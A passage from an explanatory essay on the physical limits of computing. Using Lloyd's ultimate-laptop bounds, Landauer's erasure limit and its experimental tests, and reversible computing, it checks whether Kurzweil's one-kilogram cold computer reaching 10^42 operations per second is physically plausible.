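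The same calculation gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvins, and Lloyd compares the laptop's memory to a little piece of the Big Bang. The machine would look like this only from outside, because its owner would have to know and control its exact state at every moment, so its actual entropy would be zero.

Temperature also determines how fast each bit can flip, because it measures the energy available per bit. Dividing 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second by 2.13 × 10^31 bits gives about 2.5 × 10^19 flips per bit per second. At room temperature the rate is about 10^13, roughly how often the atoms in a stone vibrate each second.

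Such rapid flipping makes it hard to coordinate the parts of the machine. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross ten centimetres, and in that time each bit flips about ten billion times. Each side of the laptop would perform many operations before a signal could arrive from the other, so only highly parallel tasks would suit it.

Squeezing the same mass into a smaller space shortens the delay but reduces the memory. Jacob Bekenstein found a general limit on memory: the entropy of an object with energy E and radius R is at most 2πkRE/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This Bekenstein bound allows about 10^42 bits for a kilogram in a litre, far more than the laptop's 10^31. A black hole reaches the bound exactly. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and could hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, and its speed limit is still 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second. A signal could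 travel round it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it could work through a task one step after another. It would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. The user would have to recover the answer from its radiation, and Lloyd says in the Edge talk that he doesn't know whether that radiation carries any information about what went in.

### An energy check on the cold computer

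These results make it possible to test Kurzweil's claim that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^42 calculations per second and stay cool. *Spacetime foam* (Ng, 2008) gives the maximum speed as 4/h times the energy "available for computation". The mass-energy of a rock is not available, because its protons and neutrons cannot simply turn into radiation. Margolus and Levitin say that if a system cannot go below some energy, its energy should be measured from that minimum. For a rock, the minimum is its energy at absolute zero.

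A system in its ground state has one definite energy, so it never reaches a distinguishable state. Electrons that circulate in undisturbed atoms therefore contribute no operations, however high their frequencies, and the electron motion that continues in a rock at absolute zero does not add to the count. Margolus and Levitin make the same point about an isolated atom.

What remains is heat. According to chemical tables, warming 60 grams of quartz from absolute zero to room temperature takes about 6,900 joules, which is 1.15 × 10^5 joules per kilogram. This is enough to bring a large mug of water to the boil. Multiplied by 4/h, it permits 7 × 10^38 operations per second, or roughly 10^39. This matches the earlier estimate from the stone's entropy and the vibration of its atoms. (The two methods are not independent, since the temperature of the stone fixes both results.)

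Performing 10^42 operations per second would require an energy of 10^42 × h/4, or 1.7 × 10^8 joules, about what 40 kilograms of TNT releases. With Kurzweil's 10^25 atoms, this is about 100 electronvolts per atom. A chemical bond typically has a few electronvolts of energy. A kilogram of quartz has about 3 × 10^25 atoms, so each would need only 35 electronvolts, but about six per atom are enough to break quartz into separate atoms. A kilogram with this much heat would be a gas of ions and electrons, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

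A designer might avoid the heat by storing the machine's energy in an orderly way, so that all of it drives the logic instead of shaking the atoms. Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter imply something like this. He supposes that each of 10^25 nuclei registers one bit and that the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carry out about 10^15 operations per bit per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a bit needs one electronvolt to flip that fast, which is a realistic amount for an atom in a solid. The whole machine would hold 1.7 million joules, however, enough to warm the material by well over a thousand degrees if it escaped as heat. Lloyd also describes a smaller atom-scale computer of 10^23 bits. At the same rate per bit, it would perform 10^38 operations per second, and its logic would hold less energy than an ordinary stone holds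 as heat.

| One kilogram of matter | Energy that drives changes | Energy per atom, for 10^25 atoms | Maximum operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom-scale computer, 10^23 bits | 1.7 × 10^4 J | 0.01 eV | 10^38 |
| Heat in quartz at room temperature | 1.15 × 10^5 J | 0.07 eV | 7 × 10^38 |
| Lloyd's "ordinary matter", 10^25 bits | 1.7 × 10^6 J | 1 eV | 10^40 |
| Kurzweil's cold computer | 1.7 × 10^8 J | 100 eV | 10^42 |
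| Ultimate laptop | 9.0 × 10^16 J | 6 × 10^10 eV | 5.4 × 10^50 |

Kurzweil's figure is therefore about a thousand times too high for a rock at room temperature, and about a hundred times too high for the best orderly machine Lloyd describes in ordinary matter. By this reckoning, a cool solid cannot reach even the bottom of the range from 10^42 to 10^50 that Kurzweil expects engineers to reach.

At 10^39 operations per second, a cool one-kilogram machine would still be 10^23 times as fast as Kurzweil's estimate for a brain, but the strong version of the argument has less margin. To do 10^20 times the computation of a brain, the machine would have to reach a thousandth of its physical limit, rather than the millionth implied by Kurzweil's own numbers. If each of the brain's calculations is equivalent to ten thousand bit changes, the strong version would need a machine heavier than a kilogram,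 even if the machine were perfect. The modest version stays well within the limit in both cases.

### Jordan's objection

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. Lloyd's conclusion about computers needs a further assumption, that each operation takes the machine to a new orthogonal state or close to one. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a machine that breaks this assumption. Stephen Jordan, a physicist then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, accepts the theorem but denies that it sets a maximum speed for computing. (He states it with a minimum time twice as long as Margolus and Levitin's, which makes no difference to his argument.)

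His machine develops a design by Richard Feynman. It consists of quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in superpositions of 0 and 1. Some hold the data, and the rest act as a clock that records which step of the program the machine has reached. If the clock pointed first to step 5 and then to step 6, the two states would be orthogonal, and the theorem would limit the speed as usual. Jordan instead starts the clock in a superposition of many positions, a smooth pulse about as long as the whole program. When the pulse moves one step, it still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the state of the machine has hardly changed. The machine reaches an orthogonal state only after the pulse has travelled roughly its own length.

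A pulse that wide would normally be a problem, because part of the program would already have run at the start and part would not yet have run at the end. Jordan solves this by adding idle steps before and after the program. With G idle steps on each side of a G-step program, the pulse begins in the first idle stretch, passes through the program and ends in the last idle stretch, going through essentially three orthogonal states however large G is. The timing of each step is uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the steps still happen in the right order. Jordan also gives an example that allows for the gradual spreading of the pulse, in which the machine has 2G idle steps on each side and finishes its program with a probability of at least 88 per cent.

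In this design, the average energy falls in proportion to 1/G² as the program gets longer, while the number of steps per second falls only in proportion to 1/G. The number of steps per second per joule therefore grows with G without limit.

Jordan thinks it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. If the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, his machine needs less energy for its speed as the program gets longer, but it does not become faster. To make it faster without adding energy, an engineer would have to strengthen the forces in proportion to G², or to G in a second version of the design. He leaves open whether some other design could avoid this, and whether a machine with so little energy could cope with noise and imperfect parts.

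He suggests that the distance between qubits could still limit speed even if energy does not. If qubits have a minimum spacing, neighbours need a minimum time to interact, because signals can travel no faster than light. The atoms in quartz are about 2.3 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light covers this distance in 8 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of quartz in which every atom exchanged signals with a neighbour that fast would perform about 4 × 10^43 operations per second. This is higher than 10^42, so the speed of light alone does not rule out Kurzweil's cold computer.

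Jordan's machine would not bring a cold kilogram to 10^42 operations per second either. The basic version of its clock needs about one extra qubit for each step of the program, and a single pulse travels through all of these qubits. A longer program therefore saves energy but needs more matter, and with forces of fixed strength, each kilogram performs fewer operations per second. Jordan describes a more compact clock, but it requires more qubits to interact at once. So the energy limit of about 10^39 holds for machines in which each gate makes a distinguishable change, as the gates of classical computers do. It has not been proven for quantum machines in general, and a proof would need a further assumption about forces or distances.

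### From an upper bound to a machine

The energy check rules out a cool rock that performs 10^42 ordinary operations per second, but an upper bound does not show that any machine will approach it. Several bounds apply to a computer at once, and its performance cannot exceed the lowest. Lloyd's limit of 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second applies to every kilogram of matter, including brain or sand, so it gives no reason to favour one design over another.

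There is some evidence that matter can reach the bound in small cases. Lloyd points out that existing quantum computers flip single bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy involved. In one type, the bit is the spin of an atomic nucleus in a magnetic field, and the relevant energy is the spin's energy in that field. For a proton in a field of ten tesla, the minimum time is about a billionth of a second. This is slower than a good transistor, even though it meets the bound, because the spin's energy is only about 10^-15 of the proton's mass-energy. These devices show that the theorem is a realistic limit for a given amount of energy, but not that anyone could put more of the mass-energy to use.

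Matter at high energies is hard to compute with because its interactions are hard to control. Lloyd considers a collision of two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven, which could perform about ten thousand operations on ten thousand bits in about 10^-25 seconds, though nobody expects to run ordinary software on it. In theory, almost any quantum system can perform any computation if someone can control the interactions among its parts, and Lloyd simply assumes such control for the ultimate laptop. He notes that all current designs for quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures because their builders need to control the parts.

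Errors set another limit, because correcting them releases heat. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop could radiate erroneous bits from its surface fast enough to avoid overheating only if fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He concludes that a real machine would need to run well below the maximum speed.

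Lloyd expects the limit on memory to be easier to approach than the limit on speed, since storing one bit per atom would come within about six orders of magnitude of the maximum without a nuclear explosion. But he estimates that reading and rewriting the whole memory of the 10^23-bit computer through a connection that carries 10^12 bits per second would take about 10,000 years.

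## The least heat a computer must release: Landauer's limit

Premise 4 assumes that engineers can cool the machine. Every computer that discards a bit must release some heat, and Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*.

### Two states become one

Landauer considers a memory made of a single particle and two hollows with a hump between them. The particle stands for 0 when it is in the left hollow and 1 when it is in the right. Suppose the bit has to be set to 1. An operator who knows that the particle is on the left can move it without losing any energy. One force pushes the particle up the hump, and another slows it on the way down and recovers the energy. If the particle is already on the right, there is nothing to do. But these are two different procedures, and a computer normally applies the same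 procedure to whatever data it holds.

No single procedure can do both jobs without friction, because the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time. If one sequence of forces took both starting positions to the same final state, the reversed sequence would have to take that state to two different places, which the laws don't allow. With friction, a strong push to the right, slowly released, leaves the particle in the right-hand hollow wherever it began, and the friction turns energy into heat.

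Entropy gives the minimum amount. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 has two states and an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset it has one state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so:

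Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvins this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The same reasoning covers any operation that loses information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Two random inputs hold two bits, but the output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it holds only 0.81 bits. A gate that keeps no record of its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT of heat. (Landauer gives 1.18 kT for an equivalent example, apparently because he counted in bits and left out the factor ln 2.) Flipping a bit loses no information, because the old value can be worked out from the new one.

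Landauer calls an operation logically irreversible if its output does not determine its inputs. He believed that useful computers needed such operations, but the theory of reversible computing later showed that they do not.

### The heat of a computing rock

Kurzweil's cold computer can stay cold only if it erases almost no bits. If each of its 10^42 changes per second erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram machine would release about 3 × 10^21 watts, some 17,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even at 10^39 changes per second, roughly the most that the heat energy in a cool stone allows, it would release 17 times that sunlight.

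A machine that can get rid of one kilowatt of heat can erase at most 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second. If each calculation erases one bit, the machine could run at 35 million times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 cps for a brain, or 3,500 times if each calculation erases ten thousand bits. Landauer's limit therefore permits the modest version of the argument by a wide margin, even for machines that erase bits at every step.

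Landauer's limit constrains the strong version much more. A machine with 10^20 times the brain's computation would perform 10^36 calculations per second, and one erasure per calculation would release at least 2.9 × 10^15 watts, about a sixtieth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless the machine is the size of a planet, it would need a way to avoid erasure.

### Measuring the cost of one erasure

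For fifty years nobody tested the limit directly, because 10^-21 joules is too little heat for a thermometer to register. Physicists eventually found they could calculate the heat from the path of a particle under a microscope.

A group in Lyon carried out the first test of this kind in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it more fully. Their bit was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, which created two hollows for the bead. At full laser power, the hump between them was more than 8 kT high, enough to keep the bead in one hollow for about 50 minutes. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser until the hump was only 2.2 kT high and moved the whole cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the hollow that stood for 0. Then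 they stopped the cell and raised the hump again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. As they allowed more time for the erasure, the average heat released fell and levelled off at Landauer's limit.

The bead ended up in the correct hollow at most about 95 per cent of the time, because it could escape before the hump was back at full height. An erasure that succeeds with probability p must release at least kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] of heat. At 95 per cent this is 0.49 kT, compared with 0.69 kT for an erasure that always succeeds, so the group had to correct for the failures before comparing its results with the full limit.

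Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem. A camera tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across. Every hundredth of a second, a computer applied the electric force that the particle would have felt in an energy landscape the experimenters chose. With a hump 13 kT high, the particle did not slip back. The average work, extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, which agrees well with the predicted 0.69 kT.

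They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the hump in the same way but did not tilt the landscape. The particle ended up on either side at random, so nothing was erased, and the work came to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is good evidence that the work needed for erasure is due to losing information and not to handling the particle. Individual erasures sometimes took less work than the limit, which applies only to the average. The results of both experiments exclude the energy used by the laser, the camera and the computer, which was vastly greater.

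Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, review other tests with trapped ions, nuclear magnetic resonance and superconducting circuits.

### The superconducting bit of 2026

Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a bit that could in principle become part of a computer. They cooled a thin strip of niobium to 4.2 kelvins, where it conducts electricity without resistance. A magnetic field can pass through the strip as a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current that tends to stick at certain points in the metal. Two neighbouring sticking points serve as 0 and 1. The team drove a vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor sensitive to movements of less than a nanometre. They determined how much work each cycle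 took from the lag between the force and the movement.

These cycles were not erasures, because the steady current put the vortex in a known place before every push, whereas Landauer's argument starts with a bit in an unknown state. The team therefore simulated an erasure, using the parameters of one of its pairs of sticking points, and found that it would release about five times Landauer's limit at 150 kilohertz. They expect a practical memory could run at up to 250 megahertz while releasing about ten times the limit.

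The estimate uses the limit at 4.2 kelvins, which *Cette mémoire approche la dépense énergétique fondamentale de la physique* (Adrien, 2026) gives as about 4 × 10^-23 joules. The estimate does not include refrigeration. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvins to a room at 300 kelvins. With that work included, each erasure releases 1.4 × 10^-20 joules of heat into the room, five times the limit at room temperature. The ratio is still five because an ideal refrigerator multiplies the heat by the same factor by which cooling lowers the limit.

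Real refrigerators use several times more energy than ideal ones. Amir (2026) notes in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* that this considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Running a computer cold saves energy overall only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space.

### The cost of speed

An erasure would have to be infinitely slow to reach the limit. In the experiment by Jun and colleagues, the extra work above the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. An erasure lasting 15 seconds required about 2.1 kT of work, and getting within 10 per cent of the limit would have taken about five minutes. The times were long because the particle had to drift five micrometres through water. The time needed grows with the square of the distance, so a much smaller device could be much faster for the same extra work.

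The heat a device releases depends on how it moves between states as well as how fast. *Przez dekady godziliśmy się na gorące komputery* (Łysoń, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University and the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory used an automated search to find the best way to raise the voltage across liquid crystals. The best schedule was fast at first, slow near the point where the molecules begin to reorient, and then fast again. It wasted about a third as much energy as a steady increase. The experiment used a liquid crystal cell rather than a transistor, and the team plans to try the method next on ferroelectric devices, which are closer to computer memory.

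### The cost of reliability

A bit also has to withstand the random jostling of atoms. If the hump has height E, each jostle has roughly an e^(−E/kT) chance of knocking the particle over it. A hump of only kT ln 2 would be useless, because about half of the jostles would knock the particle over. The table is for a single bit at 300 kelvins, with 10^12 jostles per second, a typical rate for atomic vibrations.

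| Height of the hump | Multiple of kT ln 2 | Average time before the bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV | 1 | 2 trillionths of a second |
| 0.5 eV | 28 | a quarter of a millisecond |
| 1 eV | 56 | 17 hours |
| 1.5 eV | 84 | 500,000 years |
| 2 eV | 112 | 10^14 years |

This is why some engineers give about one electronvolt per bit as the practical minimum. That is enough for a bit that a computer uses immediately or keeps refreshing, but too little for long-term storage. In a gigabyte held at one electronvolt, about 130,000 bits would flip every second. Landauer likewise wrote in his paper that a single particle can store a bit at room temperature if the hump is several electronvolts high.

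### Energy stored and energy lost

The energy that protects a bit does not have to become heat. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalls that in the 1950s people casually assumed that the energy associated with a bit was also the energy a computer had to dissipate. He had already stressed the difference in *Information Is Physical*, writing that a computer has no unavoidable energy consumption per step. In the feedback trap, for example, the hump was 13 kT high, but an erasure took only 0.71 kT because the experimenters lowered the hump before moving the particle and raised it again afterwards.

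The sticking points in the niobium strip cannot be lowered in this way. The current has to tilt the landscape until the vortex gets over the hump and drops into the other hollow, and the energy of the drop turns into heat. A more secure bit therefore takes more energy to erase. The fivefold estimate is low partly because it comes from a pair of sticking points that held a bit only briefly. Fridman and colleagues found that an undisturbed vortex there hopped across by itself thousands of times a second. Another pair had a hump of about 130 kT, so its vortex would practically never hop, but driving it back and forth took about 3 × 10^-20 joules per cycle. By the team's conversion, an erasure takes a quarter of the energy of a fast cycle, which makes it nearly 200 times the limit for this pair.

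Moving bits also takes energy. On an ordinary chip, sending a 1 along a wire means charging the wire, and the circuit later loses that energy as heat. For a wire one millimetre long at 0.7 volts, the loss is around 10^-13 joules, about thirty million times Landauer's limit, but this is a limit of engineering. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) sent vortices round a ring of 256 superconducting junctions. Each one-step shift dissipated less than kT ln 2 at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. This is consistent with Landauer's limit because the ring moves information without erasing it. A second ring, which included components designed for reversible computing, dissipated about 16 times the limit, apparently because the vortices moved through it unevenly.

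*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result with ordinary electric charge. When experimenters moved charge slowly through a resistor without erasing known information, the process released much less heat than kT ln 2.

### The general form of the limit

The formula kT ln 2 applies to one random bit. Researchers in stochastic thermodynamics, which studies small systems subject to random fluctuations, have extended it to whole computations. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute is one of the leading figures in this work. In the general form, the average heat is at least

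kT (S_before − S_after)

where S = −Σ p ln p, and the sum runs over the probabilities p of the computer's possible logical states. (This assumes that the states have equal energy and equal internal entropy.) The formula gives kT ln 2 for resetting a random bit, 0.82 kT for the AND gate and zero for a bit that is always 1.

A real device releases more heat than this limit. Some of the excess comes from friction and from running the device quickly. Another part, called the mismatch cost, arises when the data differ from those the device suits best. Suppose an eraser releases the minimum heat on random bits and then receives a long run of 1s. Those bits have no entropy to remove, but the eraser performs the same operation and still releases kT ln 2 for each of them. Landauer wrote in 1961 that regularities in the data can reduce the heat, but only if the designer knows about them and adapts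 the reset procedure. For example, two bits that always agree contain only one bit of information. Erasing them separately releases 2kT ln 2, while a procedure that uses one to clear the other can release half as much.

The modern theory also distinguishes logical reversibility from thermodynamic reversibility. A process is thermodynamically reversible if it leaves the total entropy of the computer and its surroundings unchanged. Erasing a random bit very slowly is logically irreversible, but it can be thermodynamically reversible, because k ln 2 of entropy moves from the bit into the surroundings. If the bit later becomes random again in a controlled way, it can take the entropy back and cool its surroundings. In the simulations by Fridman and colleagues, for example, the net work fell well below Landauer's limit when the vortex had time to randomise after an erasure.

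Bits inside a computer are rarely random in this sense. If a machine has computed a result from data it still holds, the result adds no entropy, because it can be recomputed from that data. A standard reset erases the result without using that data, so it still releases kT ln 2 of heat per bit and permanently raises the total entropy. Even flipping a bit, which is logically reversible, releases a great deal of heat in an ordinary chip.

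### Norton's criticism and the replies

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for two decades that the usual proofs of Landauer's principle do not work. His most recent paper on the subject is *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton, 2025).

One of his objections concerns the entropy that the proofs assign to a bit before erasure. A bit that stores data stays at either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which, whereas a gas molecule moves around its whole box. Critics therefore deny that the bit has a thermodynamic entropy of k ln 2 to lose. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) similarly argues that the two values would have the assumed probabilities only after thermal jumps had destroyed the data.

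Landauer answered that a computer applies its reset to a long series of 0s and 1s, and that the average over that series is what counts. The Lyon experiment offers some support, because the experimenters knew where the bead started in each run, with equal numbers of runs from each side, but their procedure did not use this knowledge, and the heat still approached the limit. However, the lowered hump let the bead jump roughly once every ten seconds, so the procedure could scramble the data during the reset. A critic could still ask whether some other procedure might avoid the heat. Landauer's argument from time reversal is more general. The basic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so whatever the procedure, the difference between 0 and 1 must survive somewhere in the surroundings.

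Norton's other objection, quoted in *Energy Requirement of Control* (2011), is that the proofs "selectively neglect thermal fluctuations". They assume that molecular processes can run so slowly and gently that they create almost no entropy. But a process this gentle is as likely to drift backwards as forwards, and pushing it to completion creates entropy. On Norton's account, achieving odds of 20 to 1 that it finishes creates at least k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. He concludes that molecular processes always exceed Landauer's limit and that the principle is therefore irrelevant in practice.

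According to *Shakin' All Over* (2020), the philosophers James Ladyman and Katie Robertson argued that Norton had not established his conclusion, though they acknowledged a concern about the assumption that molecular processes can run with negligible loss. The paper then derives Landauer's principle from statistical mechanics without neglecting fluctuations or assuming that any process is thermodynamically reversible. If this derivation is right, kT ln 2 is a lower bound on the average heat, and how closely a device can approach it is a separate question. The work measured in the feedback trap's control run was very close to zero, but it included only the work done on the particle. The losses that worry Norton could occur in the equipment that drives the process.

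If Norton's second objection is right, a molecular-scale machine must release heat to drive its steps forward even when it erases nothing. That would threaten reversible computing, the main proposal for escaping Landauer's limit, and it would not make a computing rock any easier to cool.

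## Reversible computing: whether the heat limit can be avoided

Landauer's limit applies only to bits that a computer erases, so a machine that erased nothing would avoid it. Reversible computing aims to build such a machine, in which every step can be undone because each state has only one possible predecessor. Kurzweil's cold computer can stay cold only if reversible computing works.

Landauer knew that a computer could avoid erasing data by saving everything it would otherwise throw away. He thought this only postponed the problem, because the memory would fill up and need to be cleared. Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, found a way to clear it without erasing data.

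### Gates that keep their inputs

An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible inputs give the same output. The Toffoli gate, devised by the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original three bits.

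Suppose a circuit has to find out whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. Two ordinary AND gates can do this, but if they keep only the answer, they lose about 2.5 bits of information when the inputs are random. A reversible circuit needs two more bits, t and y, which both start at 0:

1. A Toffoli gate acts on a, b and t, and t becomes a AND b.
2. A second gate acts on t, c and y, and y becomes the answer.
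3. A third gate acts on a, b and t again, and t returns to 0.

For example, if a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, then t changes to 1, y stays at 0, and t changes back to 0. The circuit ends with its inputs unchanged, the answer in y, and t ready for the next calculation. It uses one bit of temporary memory and one more gate than the ordinary circuit.

Edward Fredkin, who worked with Toffoli, devised another gate that does the same job. The Fredkin gate swaps its second and third bits if the first is 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it again ends up as the AND of the starting values of the first two. The Fredkin gate never changes the number of 1s, which is useful in a machine that represents each 1 by a solid object.

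### Compute, copy, run backwards

Bennett (1973) showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* how to make any program reversible. The computer first runs the program and records each step on a separate history tape, in enough detail to undo it. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which loses no information. Finally, it runs the program backwards, and each backward step blanks the record of the step it undoes. The computer ends up with the original input, the answer and an empty history tape.

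Without the copy, the backward run would also undo the answer. The backward run can clear the history because the input and the program determine every entry in it.

The procedure roughly doubles the number of steps. Its main drawback is memory, because a program of a trillion steps needs a trillion records, even if it otherwise uses only a few thousand bits. Bennett therefore suggested dividing a long program into segments. The computer clears its history after each segment and keeps only a checkpoint, a copy of its complete state. After finishing the last segment and copying the answer, it reverses the whole sequence to remove the checkpoints. Every step runs four times instead of twice, but for a program of n steps with checkpoints of size s, the temporary memory falls to about 2√(ns).

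In 1989 Bennett extended this idea to groups of segments, groups of those groups, and so on. With groups of k at each of m levels, the computer gets through k^m segments by running (2k − 1)^m of them, forwards or backwards, and it never holds more than m(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For a program of about a million segments, this gives a wide choice:

| Grouping | Average runs of each segment | Most checkpoints held at once |
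|---|---|---|
| One group of a million | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Two levels of a thousand | 4 | 2,000 |
| Six levels of ten | 47 | 55 |
| Twenty levels of two | 3,300 | 21 |

In general, a program that takes time T can run reversibly in time proportional to T^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of T. A smaller ε requires more memory. Nobody knows whether another method could keep both time and memory within a constant factor of the original program's, according to *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026).

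The extra runs also use energy if each step gives off a little heat. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) worked out when erasing uses less energy. If erasing a checkpoint takes no more energy than a reversible move, the computer should always erase. If erasing takes eight times as much energy and the memory has room for four checkpoints, the best plan for a long program is to advance four segments with nine reversible moves and erase one old checkpoint. This uses as much energy as 17 reversible moves, compared with 36 for erasing a checkpoint after every segment. A practical reversible computer with limited memory would therefore still erase some of its data.

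### Why speed produces heat

A computer that erases nothing can still lose energy to friction, electrical resistance and similar effects. Bennett's *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) compares two idealised ways of keeping these losses small.

Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of billiard balls. A ball stands for 1 and a missing ball for 0, and the balls perform logic by bouncing off one another and fixed mirrors. With perfectly elastic collisions, the machine would run at full speed and release no heat. But each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths. An initial error of one part in 10^15 would make the motion unpredictable after a few dozen collisions. Bennett calculates that even in a perfect apparatus, the changing gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. The machine would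 need repeated corrections to these paths, and the corrections would release heat.

Bennett's own proposal uses thermal motion instead of resisting it. In a "Brownian" computer, random jostling moves the parts both forwards and backwards through the program, and a weak force makes forward steps slightly more common. Cells already have machinery of this kind. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes from DNA into RNA, adds about 30 units per second in bacteria and dissipates about 20 kT for each. If its raw materials were only 10 per cent more concentrated than at equilibrium, it would take eleven steps forward for every ten back and dissipate about 0.1 kT per net step, but it would be much slower. When the energy dissipated per step, ε, is well below kT, the net speed is Gε/kT, where G is the number of forward jumps per second, so halving the heat per step halves the speed.

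This formula implies a limit for a kilogram of matter. Suppose that each of its 10^25 atoms were a working part that jumped 10^13 times per second, about as often as atoms vibrate. To keep the machine at 100 watts at room temperature, each part could take only about 150,000 net steps per second, for a total of 1.5 × 10^30 operations per second. This is 10^14 times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain and far more than the modest version of the argument requires, but the strong version requires 10^36. Because a faster machine takes more steps and releases more heat per step, its heat output grows with the square of its speed. At 10^36 operations per second, it would release about 4 × 10^13 watts. A billiard-ball machine would avoid this limit if its balls could be kept on course.

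Norton's objection, that a molecular process must dissipate about 3 kT to complete reliably, also applies here. Bennett's machine doesn't have to dissipate this much at every step, because it can drift back and forth freely as long as it finally reaches the end. Dissipating an extra few kT at the last step makes it about 95 per cent likely to be found there, however long the program is. A computer with many parts working in parallel is harder to defend, since the parts have to wait for one another and many intermediate steps must be completed on time. If every operation dissipated 3 kT, 100 watts would still support 8 × 10^21 operations per second, which is 800,000 times Kurzweil's figure for a brain. Norton's objection would therefore defeat the strong version but not the modest one.

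Electronic circuits face a similar trade-off. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to the full supply voltage V, which wastes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt). Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and let the charge flow back into the supply afterwards. *RENESIS* (Thornton 2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, gives the loss as (RC/T)CV², where R is the resistance and T is the time the voltage takes to rise. If T is a hundred times RC, the circuit wastes a fiftieth as much energy as an ordinary one. Raising the voltage even more slowly eventually stops helping, because transistors leak current all the time. Each circuit therefore has a most efficient speed, and a claimed energy saving is hard to judge without knowing the speed.

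Avoiding data erasure also has a practical benefit in adiabatic circuits. Charge can return to the supply only along a path that depends on the bit's value. If a gate discards that value, the charge cannot return and the gate loses energy on the scale of CV². Thornton puts the switching energy of today's chips at about a million times Landauer's limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before computers approach that limit.

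### The cost of correcting errors

Running a program backwards cannot remove a random error, because the program's input does not determine the error. Correcting it means removing its entropy from the computer, which is an erasure and releases heat.

At Kurzweil's illustrative rate of one error in 10^10 operations, a machine performing 10^42 operations per second would make 10^32 errors per second. If correcting each one erased a single bit at room temperature, the corrections would release about 3 × 10^11 watts from one kilogram, as much as 300 large power stations produce. Keeping the heat to 100 watts would require an error rate of about one in 3 × 10^19. Slower machines have a much easier time:

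| Operations per second | Heat from corrections at one error in 10^10 | Error rate that keeps corrections to 100 W |
|---|---|---|
| 10^42 (Kurzweil's cold computer) | 3 × 10^11 W | one in 3 × 10^19 |
| 10^39 (energy limit for a cool stone) | 3 × 10^8 W | one in 3 × 10^16 |
| 10^36 (strong version) | 3 × 10^5 W | one in 3 × 10^13 |
| 10^22 (a million brains) | 3 × 10^-9 W | any |

One bit per error is optimistic, because the computer has to find each error before correcting it. Recording which operation in ten billion failed takes about 35 bits. Erasing that record as well raises the heat at 10^42 operations per second to about 10^13 watts, and limiting the heat to 100 watts would require an error rate of one in 2 × 10^21 operations.

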